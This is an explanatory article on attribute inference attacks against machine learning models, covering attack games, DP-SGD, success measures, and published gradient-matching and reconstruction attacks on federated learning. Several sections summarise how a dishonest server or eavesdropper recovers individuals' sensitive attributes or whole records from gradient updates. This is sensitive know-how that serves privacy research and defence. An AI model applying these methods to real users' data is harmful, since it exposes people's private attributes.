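# Attribute inference attacks on models trained with gradient descent, and why they are harder to bound than membership inference

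## What is attribute inference, and how is it measured?

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker tries to learn a sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis, a purchase or an age, in one record of a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already knows the rest of the record and has access to the trained model or to the updates that produced it.

UCI's *Adult* dataset, extracted from the 1994 US Census database, holds records on 48,842 people. The first row in the Hugging Face copy describes a 39-year-old man who does clerical work for a state government. He has a bachelor's degree, has never married, works 40 hours a week and earns no more than $50,000 a year. Suppose a bank trains a model on these records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and an acquaintance of the man knows everything in his row except his age. Could she use the model to work out his age?

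An attacker who wants to infer a man's age could make a fair guess without the model. If he is a clerk who has never married and works full time, he is more likely to be 30 than 80, and census statistics would improve the guess. The success rate of such a guess is the imputation baseline, and the attacker has learned something about the man from the model only if using it lets her do better.

In membership inference, the better-known attack on training data, the attacker tries to find out whether a record was used for training. Whether membership inference or attribute inference matters more depends on the data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with some infection, then learning that a person's record was used reveals that the person had the infection. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) points out that taking part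 in a census is not sensitive, but that a stranger who learns a participant's age or race from the results has breached that person's privacy.

### The attribute game and the membership game

Researchers usually define these attacks as games, a method borrowed from cryptography. A challenger runs the training and keeps a secret, and an attacker tries to guess it. *SoK*, a survey of such games (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), found that even among versions of membership inference, small differences in the rules can substantially change the results.

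The attribute game of Cherubin and colleagues runs as follows, with the census record as the example:

1. The challenger draws a value s for the sensitive attribute from a list of possible values, according to a probability distribution π. This distribution is the prior: what the attacker believes before seeing any model.
2. The challenger joins s to the known values φ (the job, the degree, the working hours and so on) to make a complete record z.
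3. The challenger trains a model for T steps on z together with a set D of other records.
4. The attacker receives the output of the training, along with φ, the list of possible values, the prior, the training algorithm and every record in D. She names a value, and wins if it equals s.

For age in the Adult data, the list runs from 17 to 90. The challenger draws a new age instead of using the man's real one, so the model may well train on a row in which he is 52. Drawing the age this way makes it possible to calculate the attacker's probability of success. The secret doesn't have to be an input to the model. The attacker could know the age and try to guess the income, which is the label the model learns to predict.

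Few real attackers know every other record in the training set. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the reason for assuming such an attacker is that any limit on her success also applies to anyone who knows less. The limit also covers an attacker who planted some of the training records. An earlier formulation by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, assumes a more realistic attacker, who knows the size of the training set and the population it came from but none of the other records.

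In the membership game, the attacker knows the whole record, including age. The game has two forms. In the add-remove form, the challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to train on D alone or on D plus the record z, and the attacker has to say which. In the replace-one form, the attacker knows two complete records, z₀ and z₁. The challenger adds one of them to D before training, so the training set is the same size either way, and the attacker has to say which one was added.

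Attribute inference is closely related to the replace-one form of membership inference. If a person's age is equally likely to be 39 or 52, with no other possibilities, then the attribute game is a replace-one membership test between two records that differ only in age.

### Training by gradient descent, with and without noise

How does an age get into a model in the first place? A neural network computes its predictions from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the network does on a record z. The per-example gradient of record zᵢ,

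gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ),

is a vector with one entry for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on that record rises as the parameter increases. Moving the parameters a little way against gᵢ therefore makes the prediction for zᵢ better. Ordinary mini-batch gradient descent takes a random batch of records, averages their gradients, and moves θ a short distance against the average. The learning rate η sets the distance. Then it does the same with another batch, often many thousands of times over.

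The calculation of gᵢ uses every input value in the record, as well as the label. Changing the age from 39 to 52 will normally change the gradient, and therefore the update and the model. The ordinary training procedure does not limit the size of this effect.

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, does limit it. The standard version comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They considered the simpler course of training as usual and adding noise to the finished parameters, and rejected it. In general nobody has a tight account of how the final parameters depend on a single record, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. So they put the protection inside each training step, which has four parts:

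- Sample. Each of the N records enters the batch independently with probability p = L/N, the sampling rate, where L is the average batch size.
- Clip. The algorithm replaces each gradient gᵢ in the batch by ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient longer than the clipping norm C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. A shorter one stays as it is.
- Add noise. The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by L to get a noisy average G.
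- Update. The new parameters are θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηG.

The number σ is the noise multiplier. Because the noise scales with C, privacy depends on σ rather than on the absolute amount of noise. Cherubin and colleagues trained on 32,561 records from the Adult data with L = 256, which makes p a little under 0.008, and with σ = 3.51. One record can change the sum by at most C, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 3.51C, so the record is well hidden in a single step. But they trained for 30 epochs, where an epoch is the number of steps it takes to process N records on average. Each record therefore entered a batch about 30 times, and an attacker who sees every step can combine the little that each one reveals.

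In practice, software often shuffles the records and splits them into fixed-size batches, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues did this too. The independent sampling in the first part of the step is an assumption that simplifies the analysis.

### What the attacker sees

The best-informed attacker sees the model's parameters after every update. She can recover the noisy average gradient G by dividing the difference between consecutive sets of parameters by the learning rate. This is realistic in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a joint model by sending in updates but not their data, and the party that collects the updates can read them. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) observe in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* that a gradient contains more detailed information about the small batch used to compute it than the model's parameters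 do.

A second kind of attacker has only the final weights, the model's parameters at the end of training. Anyone who downloads an open model or extracts a model from an app has this kind of access, usually called white-box access. A third kind of attacker has black-box access, which means she can send the model inputs and read its answers, as a customer of a cloud service does. Some services return a confidence for every possible label, while others return only the top-ranked label, which gives her less information.

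Each of these attackers can do whatever the next one can. An attacker who sees all the updates also has the final weights, and anyone with the weights can compute any of the model's answers. A bound that holds against the strongest attacker therefore holds against the others, but it may greatly overstate what they can achieve. Cherubin and colleagues tried to derive a tighter bound for an attacker who sees only the final weights, but reported that they had not succeeded.

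The distinction also affects which defence makes sense. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) recommends ordinary access controls as the main protection for gradients and half-trained models, since few people need to see them. Access controls are less suited to final weights and predictions, because models are often built so that others can use them.

### Differential privacy

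The guarantee that DP-SGD provides is differential privacy. Let M be a randomised algorithm, here the whole training procedure, and call two datasets X and X′ neighbours if they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if for all neighbours X and X′, and for every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ.

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus δ. When ε and δ are both 0, the output doesn't depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 22,000 when ε = 10. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, people who release simple statistics typically keep ε below 1, while people who train deep networks accept values as high as 10.

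The term δ should be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Suppose that, for each record, an algorithm has probability δ of producing an output that would be impossible without that record. The algorithm then exposes δn people on average, which should be far below one.

"Differ in one record" can mean that one dataset has an extra record (add-remove), or that both have the same size and one record has been swapped for another. These correspond to the two forms of the membership game, and the guarantee for the same ε is roughly twice as strong under the second. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but swapping a −1 for a 1 changes it by 2. Likewise, removing a record moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, but replacing it can move the sum by 2C if the two gradients point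 in opposite directions. Anyone comparing ε from two papers has to check which convention each uses. Abadi and colleagues use add-remove. With a sampling rate of 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, their method of adding up the privacy loss gives ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Differential privacy also holds under post-processing, which means that no calculation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Protecting the gradients is therefore enough, because the final weights are computed from the noisy gradients, and the model's answers from those weights.

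### Measuring the attacker's success

The parameters ε and δ describe an algorithm and do not directly give an attacker's success rate, which is easier to work out first in a toy case. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss, yes or no, and the attacker sees 1 for yes or −1 for no, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added. Her best rule is to guess yes whenever the number she sees is positive and no otherwise. She is wrong only when the noise pushes the number across zero, which happens about 16% of the time, so she is right about 84% of the time.

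Is that a lot? A success rate means little by itself. Salem and colleagues give the extreme example of an attribute with only one possible value, which any attacker will guess with 100% success and no model. One has to compare the rate with the success of the best guess from prior knowledge alone. There are two common ways of doing this:

gain over baseline = success − baseline

advantage = (success − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

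The advantage is the attacker's gain over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain. It runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect attack. For the coin toss, the baseline is 0.5, so the gain is 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34 and the advantage is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. Researchers use the word "advantage" for both quantities. Cherubin and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain, as do Salem and colleagues, while Kulynych and colleagues mostly do not. Published figures for the same attack on a fair binary secret can therefore differ by a factor of two.

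With other secrets the two measures can sit very close together or very far apart, as some made-up cases show:

| Secret | Baseline | Success | Gain over baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair binary value | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| One of 73 equally likely ages | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Diagnosis that 1 person in 1,000 has | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

An attack's success is harder to summarize for the diagnosis, because guessing "healthy" for everybody is already right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who halves the remaining errors raises accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. A reader who sees only the accuracy gain or only the reduction in errors will get a lopsided picture of the risk.

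For a fair binary secret the advantage has another reading. The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

tv(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let Q be the distribution of what the attacker sees when the answer is yes, and P the distribution when it is no. Any strategy is a choice of a set A of observations on which to guess yes. She succeeds with probability ½Q(A) + ½(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A)). The largest possible value of Q(A) − P(A) is the total variation distance tv(P, Q), so her best success probability is ½ + ½tv(P, Q) and her advantage is tv(P, Q). In the toy case, the best A is the set of positive numbers, which has probability 0.84 under Q and 0.16 under P, so her advantage is again 0.68.

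The measures are related to differential privacy through total variation distance. When ε = 0, differential privacy requires only that no event's probability differ by more than δ between neighbouring datasets, which limits the total variation distance to δ. Cherubin and colleagues report their results as Bayes security, written β*, which is one minus the largest advantage over all possible priors, so 1 means no leakage.

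Researchers still disagree somewhat about what the baseline should be. Yeom and colleagues define attribute advantage as the attacker's success on training records minus her success, with the same model, on fresh records from the same population. They chose this baseline because an accurate model can help an attacker guess anyone's attributes by capturing a real pattern in the population, and they did not want to count that as a leak about the people in the training set. They acknowledge that an attacker can raise her score under this definition by deliberately guessing badly whenever she suspects that a record is not from the training set. They therefore also offer an alternative that compares the attacker's success with that of the best guess someone could make without the model.

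All of these measures are usually averages over many records, so an attack that does no better than chance across a population may still work reliably on a few unusual people in it.

### Attacks with similar names

The terminology is not settled. The privacy attacks section of the taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has headings for data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction, but not for attribute inference. Some early papers call the attack "model inversion", but other papers use that name only for guessing the attributes of people outside the training set.

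In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about a whole dataset, such as the proportion of women in it, rather than about a single record. In full reconstruction, she tries to recover an entire record rather than one missing value, although Kulynych and colleagues treat attribute inference as a special case of reconstruction.

The most confusing overlap is the recent use of "attribute inference" to mean using a language model to guess a writer's age, location or gender from their text. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that the model does this by reasoning from clues in the text and does not need to have memorised anything about the writer.

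## How do gradients reveal an attribute, and how well do attacks on them work?

Logistic regression is the simplest model in which to see how an attribute gets into a gradient. Suppose the bank from the Adult example uses it to predict incomes. The model multiplies each feature in a record by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, z = θ·x. It then turns the score into a probability, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The label y is 1 for a person who earns more than $50,000 and 0 for anyone else, and the loss is

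ℓ = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

The loss depends on the weights only through the score. Its rate of change with the score works out as q − y, and the score's rate of change with each weight is the feature that the weight multiplies. The product of the two is the per-example gradient:

g = (q − y)x.

The factor q − y is the model's error on the record, a number between −1 and 1, and the other factor, x, is the record itself. The gradient is therefore a copy of the record, scaled by the error. An input attribute affects the gradient as one of the entries of x and by changing the prediction q, which rescales all the other entries.

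### A worked example

Let the sensitive attribute s be whether a customer was born abroad (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let the model's weight on it be 0.2. The customer earns more than $50,000, so y = 1. His known features, together with a constant 1 for the intercept, form a vector u of length 3. Without the attribute his score is 0, which gives q = 0.5. The two possible gradients are:

- If s = 0, the error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the gradient is −0.5 × (u, 0). Its length is 1.5.
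- If s = 1, the score rises to 0.2 and q to 0.550. The error is −0.450 and the gradient is −0.450 × (u, 1). Its length is 0.450 × √10 ≈ 1.42.

The gradients differ by 0.050u in the known features, which has length 0.15, and by 0.450 in the entry for s. The distance between them is √(0.15² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.47, and nearly all of it comes from the attribute's entry.

If the bank trains with DP-SGD and a clipping norm of C = 1.5, neither gradient needs clipping. The attribute sensitivity of the gradient, meaning the distance between the record's clipped gradients under the two values, is then 0.47. This is about 16% of 2C = 3, the most that replacing one record with another can move the sum of gradients. Removing the customer's record would move the sum by about 1.5, three times as far as changing his birthplace. If the secret were the label instead, the distance would reach the maximum of 3 at q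 = 0.5, where the labels 0 and 1 give exactly opposite gradients of length 1.5.

The comparison with the ceiling depends on the clipping norm:

| Clipping norm C | Attribute sensitivity | Ceiling 2C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 2 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 3 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 6 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.47 | 12 | 4% |
| 15 | 0.47 | 30 | 1.6% |

When C is above 1.5, clipping changes neither of this record's gradients, so the distance stays at 0.47 while the ceiling rises with C. Below about 1.42, clipping shortens both gradients to length C, so the distance shrinks with the ceiling as C falls. DP-SGD's noise is proportional to C, so raising C with the same noise multiplier hides this attribute better but makes the model noisier.

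For another customer, if the model already gave the right answer a 99% probability, the error and the distance between the two gradients would both be about 0.01. A record's gradient reveals little when the model already predicts that record well.

### From one record to many

An attacker who sees the gradient of a single record, without noise, can compute the attribute s exactly. The gradient's entry for the constant 1 is q − y, and its entry for the attribute is (q − y)s. She divides the second by the first and gets s.

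The same trick works on many neural networks. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gives the formulas for a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it receives every input. For each such neuron, the gradient of the weights is an error signal times the input record, and the gradient of the bias (the neuron's constant term) is the error signal alone. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the record, as long as the neuron was active.

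In practice a participant in federated learning, usually called a client, sends an update based on many records. For logistic regression on a batch of B records, the entry for the attribute becomes

(1/B) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)sᵢ,

which is one number that depends on B unknown values. The attacker needs more equations. She gets some from the other entries, because the attribute also influences each prediction, and many more if the model is a neural network with thousands of weights. Every further training round gives her another set. Whether she can solve them is a separate matter, and researchers have tried several ways.

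### Matching the update

In federated learning, the server has a copy of the model it sent to the client, so it can calculate the update that any hypothetical set of records would have caused. Lyu and Chen (2021), in *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, used this to attack a client when the server knows all but one column of the client's records.

For 1,000 people and a yes/no attribute there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in the column, so the server cannot try them all. It adjusts all of its guesses gradually instead:

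1. For each record, the attacker starts with a probability for each possible value of the attribute. She takes these from the attribute's known distribution, or picks them at random.
2. She averages the possible values according to the probabilities, so that a record may for the moment be 0.7 of a "yes", and fills in the column with the averages.
3. She calculates the gradient that the filled-in records would produce.
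4. She compares it with the client's real update by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If she has seen several rounds, she adds up the similarities.
5. She shifts the probabilities a little in the direction that increases the similarity, and goes back to step 2.

When the similarity stops rising, she reads off her guess for each record.

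The assumptions favor the attacker. In the main experiments, she knows which records the client holds, their labels, all their features except the attribute, and the attribute's overall distribution. She also isolates the client by never sending it other clients' contributions. The set-up is otherwise more realistic than in earlier work, because clients send an update only after a full pass through their data.

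Lyu and Chen tried the attack on a small neural network with 128 hidden neurons, using three datasets. Purchase100 lists which of 600 products each shopper bought. Location lists which of 446 places or types of place each user visited. Genome contains stretches of DNA with 20 positions and four possible values at each. Lyu and Chen also ran an older version of the attack that minimises the ordinary distance between the two gradients instead of the angle. Their most useful comparison is an imputation baseline, a model trained on public records to guess the attribute from the other features. The table gives the percentage of attributes each method got right.

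| Attribute | Records held by client | Matching by angle | Matching by distance | Guess from 1,000 public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, product 130 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| | 1,000 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| Purchase100, product 595 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| | 1,000 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| Location, place 69 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| | 300 | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| Genome, position 7 | 50 | 56 | 100 | 32 |
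| | 1,000 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 28.4 |

The attack works very well on clients with 50 records, and on Genome the older version does better than the newer one. For clients with 1,000 records, guessing without seeing the update would achieve most of the attack's accuracy. On product 130, the attack succeeds 83% of the time, but this baseline reaches 82%. On the other two attributes tested at this size, the attack beats the baseline by 5 and 7 percentage points. These gains somewhat overstate what a real attacker could expect, because Lyu and Chen report the best result over several choices of which rounds to use, and a real attacker would not know which choice was best.

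Changing the training conditions affected the attack in ways that fit the idea of solving equations. When the network had 1,024 hidden neurons instead of 128, accuracy on location place 69 for 300 records rose from 80% to 96%. Updates from early in training generally gave better results than those from late in training, when the errors and therefore the gradients are small. The attack was also less accurate when the client trained in small batches, because the attacker's single calculated gradient no longer matched the client's update. With 100 records, accuracy on product 595 fell from 99% to 69% when the client took many steps on batches of 8 instead of one step on all the records.

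Attacks also have trouble telling similar records apart. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), which studied attacks that reconstruct images by gradient matching, found that images with the same label are hard to distinguish because their gradients are often close to that of the whole batch. The same should apply to attributes. If two shoppers have nearly the same record and only one bought the product, swapping the guesses for the two barely changes the calculated update.

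Lyu and Chen also considered an attacker who must first find out which records the client holds. On Purchase100, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, this attacker identified membership with about 96% accuracy. Inferring the attributes was harder, even when the attacker already knew which records were members.

### Training a classifier on gradients

Matching is impossible if the attacker does not know the other features, because she cannot calculate the candidate updates. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who has only some similar data of her own, called shadow data. In their game, the challenger picks a value for the attribute, draws a batch of records that all have this value, and releases the gradient of the whole batch in each round. The attacker then does the following:

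1. She collects shadow records, 1,000 by default, from the same population. For these she knows the attribute.
2. She groups them into batches of 16, so that each batch contains, say, only women or only men, and calculates the gradient of each batch using the current model.
3. She trains a classifier (a random forest with 50 trees) to predict the attribute from the gradient.
4. She applies the classifier to the observed gradient and gets a probability for each value.
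5. She repeats this in every round that she can observe, with a new classifier each time, and combines the probabilities.

The last step uses Bayes' rule. If the gradients g₁, …, g_R from R rounds were independent of each other for a given value a, then

log P(a | g₁, …, g_R) = Σ log P(a | gᵢ) − (R − 1) log P(a) + constant.

The subtraction is needed because each round's probability already includes the prior P(a), which should count only once. Suppose women and men are equally likely initially, and each of three rounds gives an 80% chance of "women". Each round multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 64 to 1, or 98.5%. In practice, the rounds are not independent because the challenger reuses the same batch, and the classifier's mistakes can also accumulate. In a related test where the attacker had only 100 shadow records, observing ten rounds was no better than observing five.

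Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9991 for inferring gender on the Adult census data. For two classes, the AUROC is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a random batch of women than to a random batch of men, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The attacker detected 98% of the batches with a given gender while raising false alarms on 1% of the rest. On Health, a set of records on about 55,000 patients, the AUROC was 0.8122 and the attacker detected only 16% at the same rate of false alarms. Li and colleagues say the difference is due to the patients whose gender is listed as "unknown", who make up 19% of the data and have little else in common.

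These numbers are for inferring the gender shared by all 16 people in a batch from their combined gradient, by an attacker who already knew they all had the same gender. They are not the chance of learning one person's gender from an ordinary update. The attacker also knew none of the people's other features, so she could not make the educated guess that sets the imputation baseline in the attribute game. Li and colleagues instead compared her with someone who always guesses the most common value.

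Larger batches helped this attacker, whereas Lyu and Chen's attack got worse as the client's data grew. Both findings can hold because the effect of batch size depends on whether the records share the attribute. When they all do, averaging preserves the attribute's effect on the gradient and cancels out much of the other variation. In a batch of 16 independent records, the random differences in the average are a quarter as large as for a single record. In a mixed batch of that size, the effect of one person's attribute is divided by 16 and obscured by the effects of the other 15 people's attributes. Most organisations would have mixed batches, but a hospital that treats only women would have batches in which every patient has the same sex.

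Li and colleagues also removed gender from the Adult features before training, and their attack still inferred it with an AUROC of 0.9919. The gradients must have revealed gender through correlated features, such as the column that marks people as husbands or wives. Deleting a sensitive column therefore does little to stop this attack. The same correlations, rather than the gender column itself, may also explain much of the attack's success on the full data.

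### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

Li and colleagues tested five defences. They report the most detail for the version without the gender column, again on Adult with batches of 16. Without any defence, the attacker's advantage was 0.94.

Three of the defences alter the gradients by a fixed procedure. Pruning sets the smallest 99% of the entries to zero. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each entry. Adversarial perturbation adds a small change designed to make a classifier guess the wrong attribute. All three reduced the attacker's advantage to zero when she had trained her classifier on unaltered gradients. When Li and colleagues let her apply the same procedure to her shadow gradients before training, her advantage against pruning rose to 0.78.

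Adversarial perturbation was worse than no defence, and the attacker reached a perfect score. The defence calculates its perturbation from the true attribute, without any randomness, so each value produces a recognisable pattern that a classifier can learn. In *RecUP-FL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed a more elaborate defence of this type, which lets users choose the attributes to hide and perturbs gradients to fool a collection of stand-in attackers. Li and colleagues did not test *RecUP-FL*, but their result is a reason to distrust any evaluation of such a defence that leaves out attackers who know how it works.

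The fourth defence inserts a noisy layer into the network to discard information about the inputs, but it gave the attribute little protection against either kind of attacker. The fifth, DP-SGD, brought the advantage close to zero against both, but this depended on how the attacker compressed the long gradient vectors before classifying them. When she switched to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, her advantage rose from almost nothing to 0.82 at the same noise level.

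That was very little noise, with ε = 96.9 for a single step. About 15 times as much noise (ε = 6.46 per step) cut her advantage to 0.06, though the AUROC was still 0.70. She could rank batches better than chance but rarely had enough evidence to overturn the best guess from the prior. Noise on this scale also makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues also used the gradients to audit how well DP-SGD protects a single attribute, which is a different task from these attacks.

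### Rebuilding the client's model

An attacker can also guess a record's missing attribute from a trained model, by trying each possible value and keeping the one that brings the model's prediction closest to the known label. This works one record at a time, so a large dataset does not by itself make it harder. However, the attack requires a model that fits the client's records closely, and the shared model in federated learning usually does not, because it is trained to fit many clients' data.

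Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, proposed rebuilding the model a client would have had if it had trained alone. An eavesdropper sees the model the server sends the client in each round and the changed model the client returns. She trains a second model to predict how the client will change any model it receives. She then searches for a model for which the predicted change is zero, because a model the client would leave unchanged must already fit the client's data as well as possible.

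For linear regression, an attacker can recover a client's own best model exactly if the client uses all its data in every step. The client's update is then a linear function of the weights it receives, plus a constant, so d + 1 exchanges are enough for a model with d weights. For neural networks, the method is only a heuristic.

Driouich and colleagues tested the new attack with ten clients and an attacker who saw 100 of 1,000 rounds. The attacker inferred gender on Adult with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for gradient matching. For the type of journey in a dataset of airline tickets, the figures were 77.8% and 73.1%. As the clients' datasets grew, the accuracy of gradient matching on Adult fell from 77% to 61%, while that of the new attack stayed about the same. The study did not include an imputation baseline, which matters because about two thirds of the people in Adult are men,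 so always guessing "man" would be about as accurate as gradient matching was.

Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, explained when the second half of the attack should work. Take a linear model that predicts a number y, and let θₛ be its weight on a binary attribute s. The attacker subtracts the contribution of the known features from y and divides the remainder by θₛ. If the model's error on the record is e, the result is s + e/θₛ. She rounds it to 0 or 1, and goes wrong only if e is at least half as large as θₛ, so that e² ≥ θₛ²/4. If the mean of e² over all the records is E, at most a fraction 4E/θₛ² of them can have an error that large. Hence

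accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E/θₛ².

Suppose a model predicts medical bills, that smoking adds $24,000 to the prediction, and that the typical (root mean square) error is $6,000. Then E/θₛ² is 1/16, and the attacker will correctly infer whether a client smokes for at least 75% of clients. If the typical error were $12,000, this lower bound would be zero. The attack works best when the attribute has a large effect on the prediction and the model fits the client's data closely.

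Diana and colleagues then attacked neural networks that predict medical bills or incomes. Their passive attacker skips the reconstruction and uses the last model the client returned. Their active attacker is a dishonest server that keeps sending the client versions of the client's own model, so that the model fits the client's data more and more closely. The table shows the percentage of attributes inferred correctly.

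| Data and attribute | Gradient matching, passive | Client's last model, passive | Rebuilt model, active for 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills, smoking | 87.3 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| Louisiana incomes, gender | 60.4 | 75.3 | 94.3 |
| Incomes across the US, gender | 55.0 | 55.8 | 78.1 |

The difference between passive and active attackers is large for gender. In the nationwide test, which used 332,900 records split among 51 clients, a passive server did little better than chance. The Louisiana result is partly due to how the researchers divided the data, which made gender and income more closely related within each client than in the state as a whole. When they divided the records evenly, the passive attack did slightly worse than gradient matching. In the medical data, anyone who knows a person's bill and that smokers have far higher bills could, without the model, make a good guess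 at whether that person smokes.

It is unclear whether this approach also beats gradient matching when the model predicts a category. Diana and colleagues say their preliminary experiments suggest that gradient matching does better, and they offer a partial explanation. In logistic regression with a positive weight on the attribute, setting s = 1 always raises q, so the attacker guesses that each person's attribute equals their label, regardless of their other features. However, Driouich and colleagues had found that the model-based attack did better with neural networks on two classification datasets. The two teams overlap, but neither paper reconciles the results.

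### Exact recovery from mixed batches

Research from 2026 shows that gradients can still reveal individual records after many are mixed together, even though gradient matching works less well on large datasets. The attack relies on a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which outputs zero when its score is below zero. A record that leaves a neuron switched off contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch switches a neuron on, the division trick recovers that record exactly, however large the batch.

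Earlier attacks stopped after finding the records that were the only ones to activate some neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi noticed that an attacker can recover such a record and its label, subtract its contribution from all the gradients, and keep repeating the search. Some neurons that two records had activated will then have only one remaining record, which the attacker can also recover. An attacker who only observed a normally trained network recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, and all the records in a tabular batch of 64, without knowing any of their features beforehand.

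A dishonest server can learn more by choosing the model's parameters, as Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *No More Guessing*. In their attack, the server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so that each neuron switches on at a different threshold. The server then rescales the gradients of two neighbouring neurons and subtracts one from the other, which leaves only the contribution of records that lie between their thresholds. It moves the thresholds closer together in later rounds and uses a test from linear algebra to tell when a gap contains a single record. The attack recovered all 2,048 census records held by a client in 11 rounds, and could confirm in the next round that they were correct.

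Such an attacker gets every attribute of every record, far more than gradient matching recovered even with much more prior knowledge. The results on large clients must therefore be poor at least partly because matching values are hard to find, rather than because the updates lack information.

These attacks need clean gradients. Both main experiments used a fully connected first layer and clients that send the exact gradient of one batch. Diana, Xu and colleagues counted a record as recovered only if it was within 10⁻⁹ of the original, and noise of the size that DP-SGD adds would prevent that precision. They describe their attack's performance under privacy protections as largely unexplored.

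### Speech and language models

Recent work has also moved from small networks to the fine-tuning of large pretrained models. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour et al., 2025) studies speech recognition models that a client fine-tunes on one recording of one speaker. The attacker summarizes each block of the updated model's weights with a few statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. She computes the same statistics for models she has fine-tuned on speakers with known attributes, then picks the attribute whose average statistics are closest to those of the client's model.

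With the Wav2Vec2 model, the attacker could tell native from non-native English speakers, and men aged 18–24 from men aged 35–44, with 100% accuracy. Gender is easy to hear in a recording but was much harder to infer, with an accuracy of 64% for Wav2Vec2 and 46% for another model, Whisper. The samples were small (70 speakers for age), and for these three attributes all the speakers read the same sentence, which removes much of the variation an attacker would normally face.

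The pattern agrees with the formula (q − y)x, in which a larger error gives a larger gradient. Wav2Vec2 had been trained on audiobooks read by native speakers of both sexes, so foreign accents produced large errors and women's voices did not. Al-Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by first fine-tuning the model on 137 recordings that covered ten accents. The attacker's accuracy at distinguishing these accents fell from at least 90% to at most 20%. Five accents that the model had not been trained on remained easy to recognise. How much an update reveals about a person therefore depends on how well the model already performs on people like them.

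For language models, the usual way to save computation is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them, so clients share far fewer numbers. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this gives a membership attack less information, and the same presumably holds for attribute attacks. But Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, found that LoRA's weaker signal makes it harder, but not impossible, to reconstruct images from a vision model's updates. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, describe an attack on both text and images in which a dishonest server tampers with the pretrained model before distributing it, so that it can calculate the client's data directly from the LoRA gradients.

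Attribute inference in the strict sense has had less attention in this setting. *PrivTune* (2025) lists attribute inference from gradients among the threats to fine-tuning services that split a language model between the user and the provider. *MineGrad* tries to recover the text itself, as do the attacks that *AEGIS* (2026) is designed to stop. These attacks can also reveal attributes, since an attacker who recovers a sentence that mentions a diagnosis learns the diagnosis. But free text has no fixed columns, and it is harder to say what the attacker could have guessed from the rest of the document without seeing the update.

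## Does a finished model reveal more than ordinary correlations do?

Medical researchers often publish a model without releasing the patient records used to train it. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked what such a model reveals about patients' genes.

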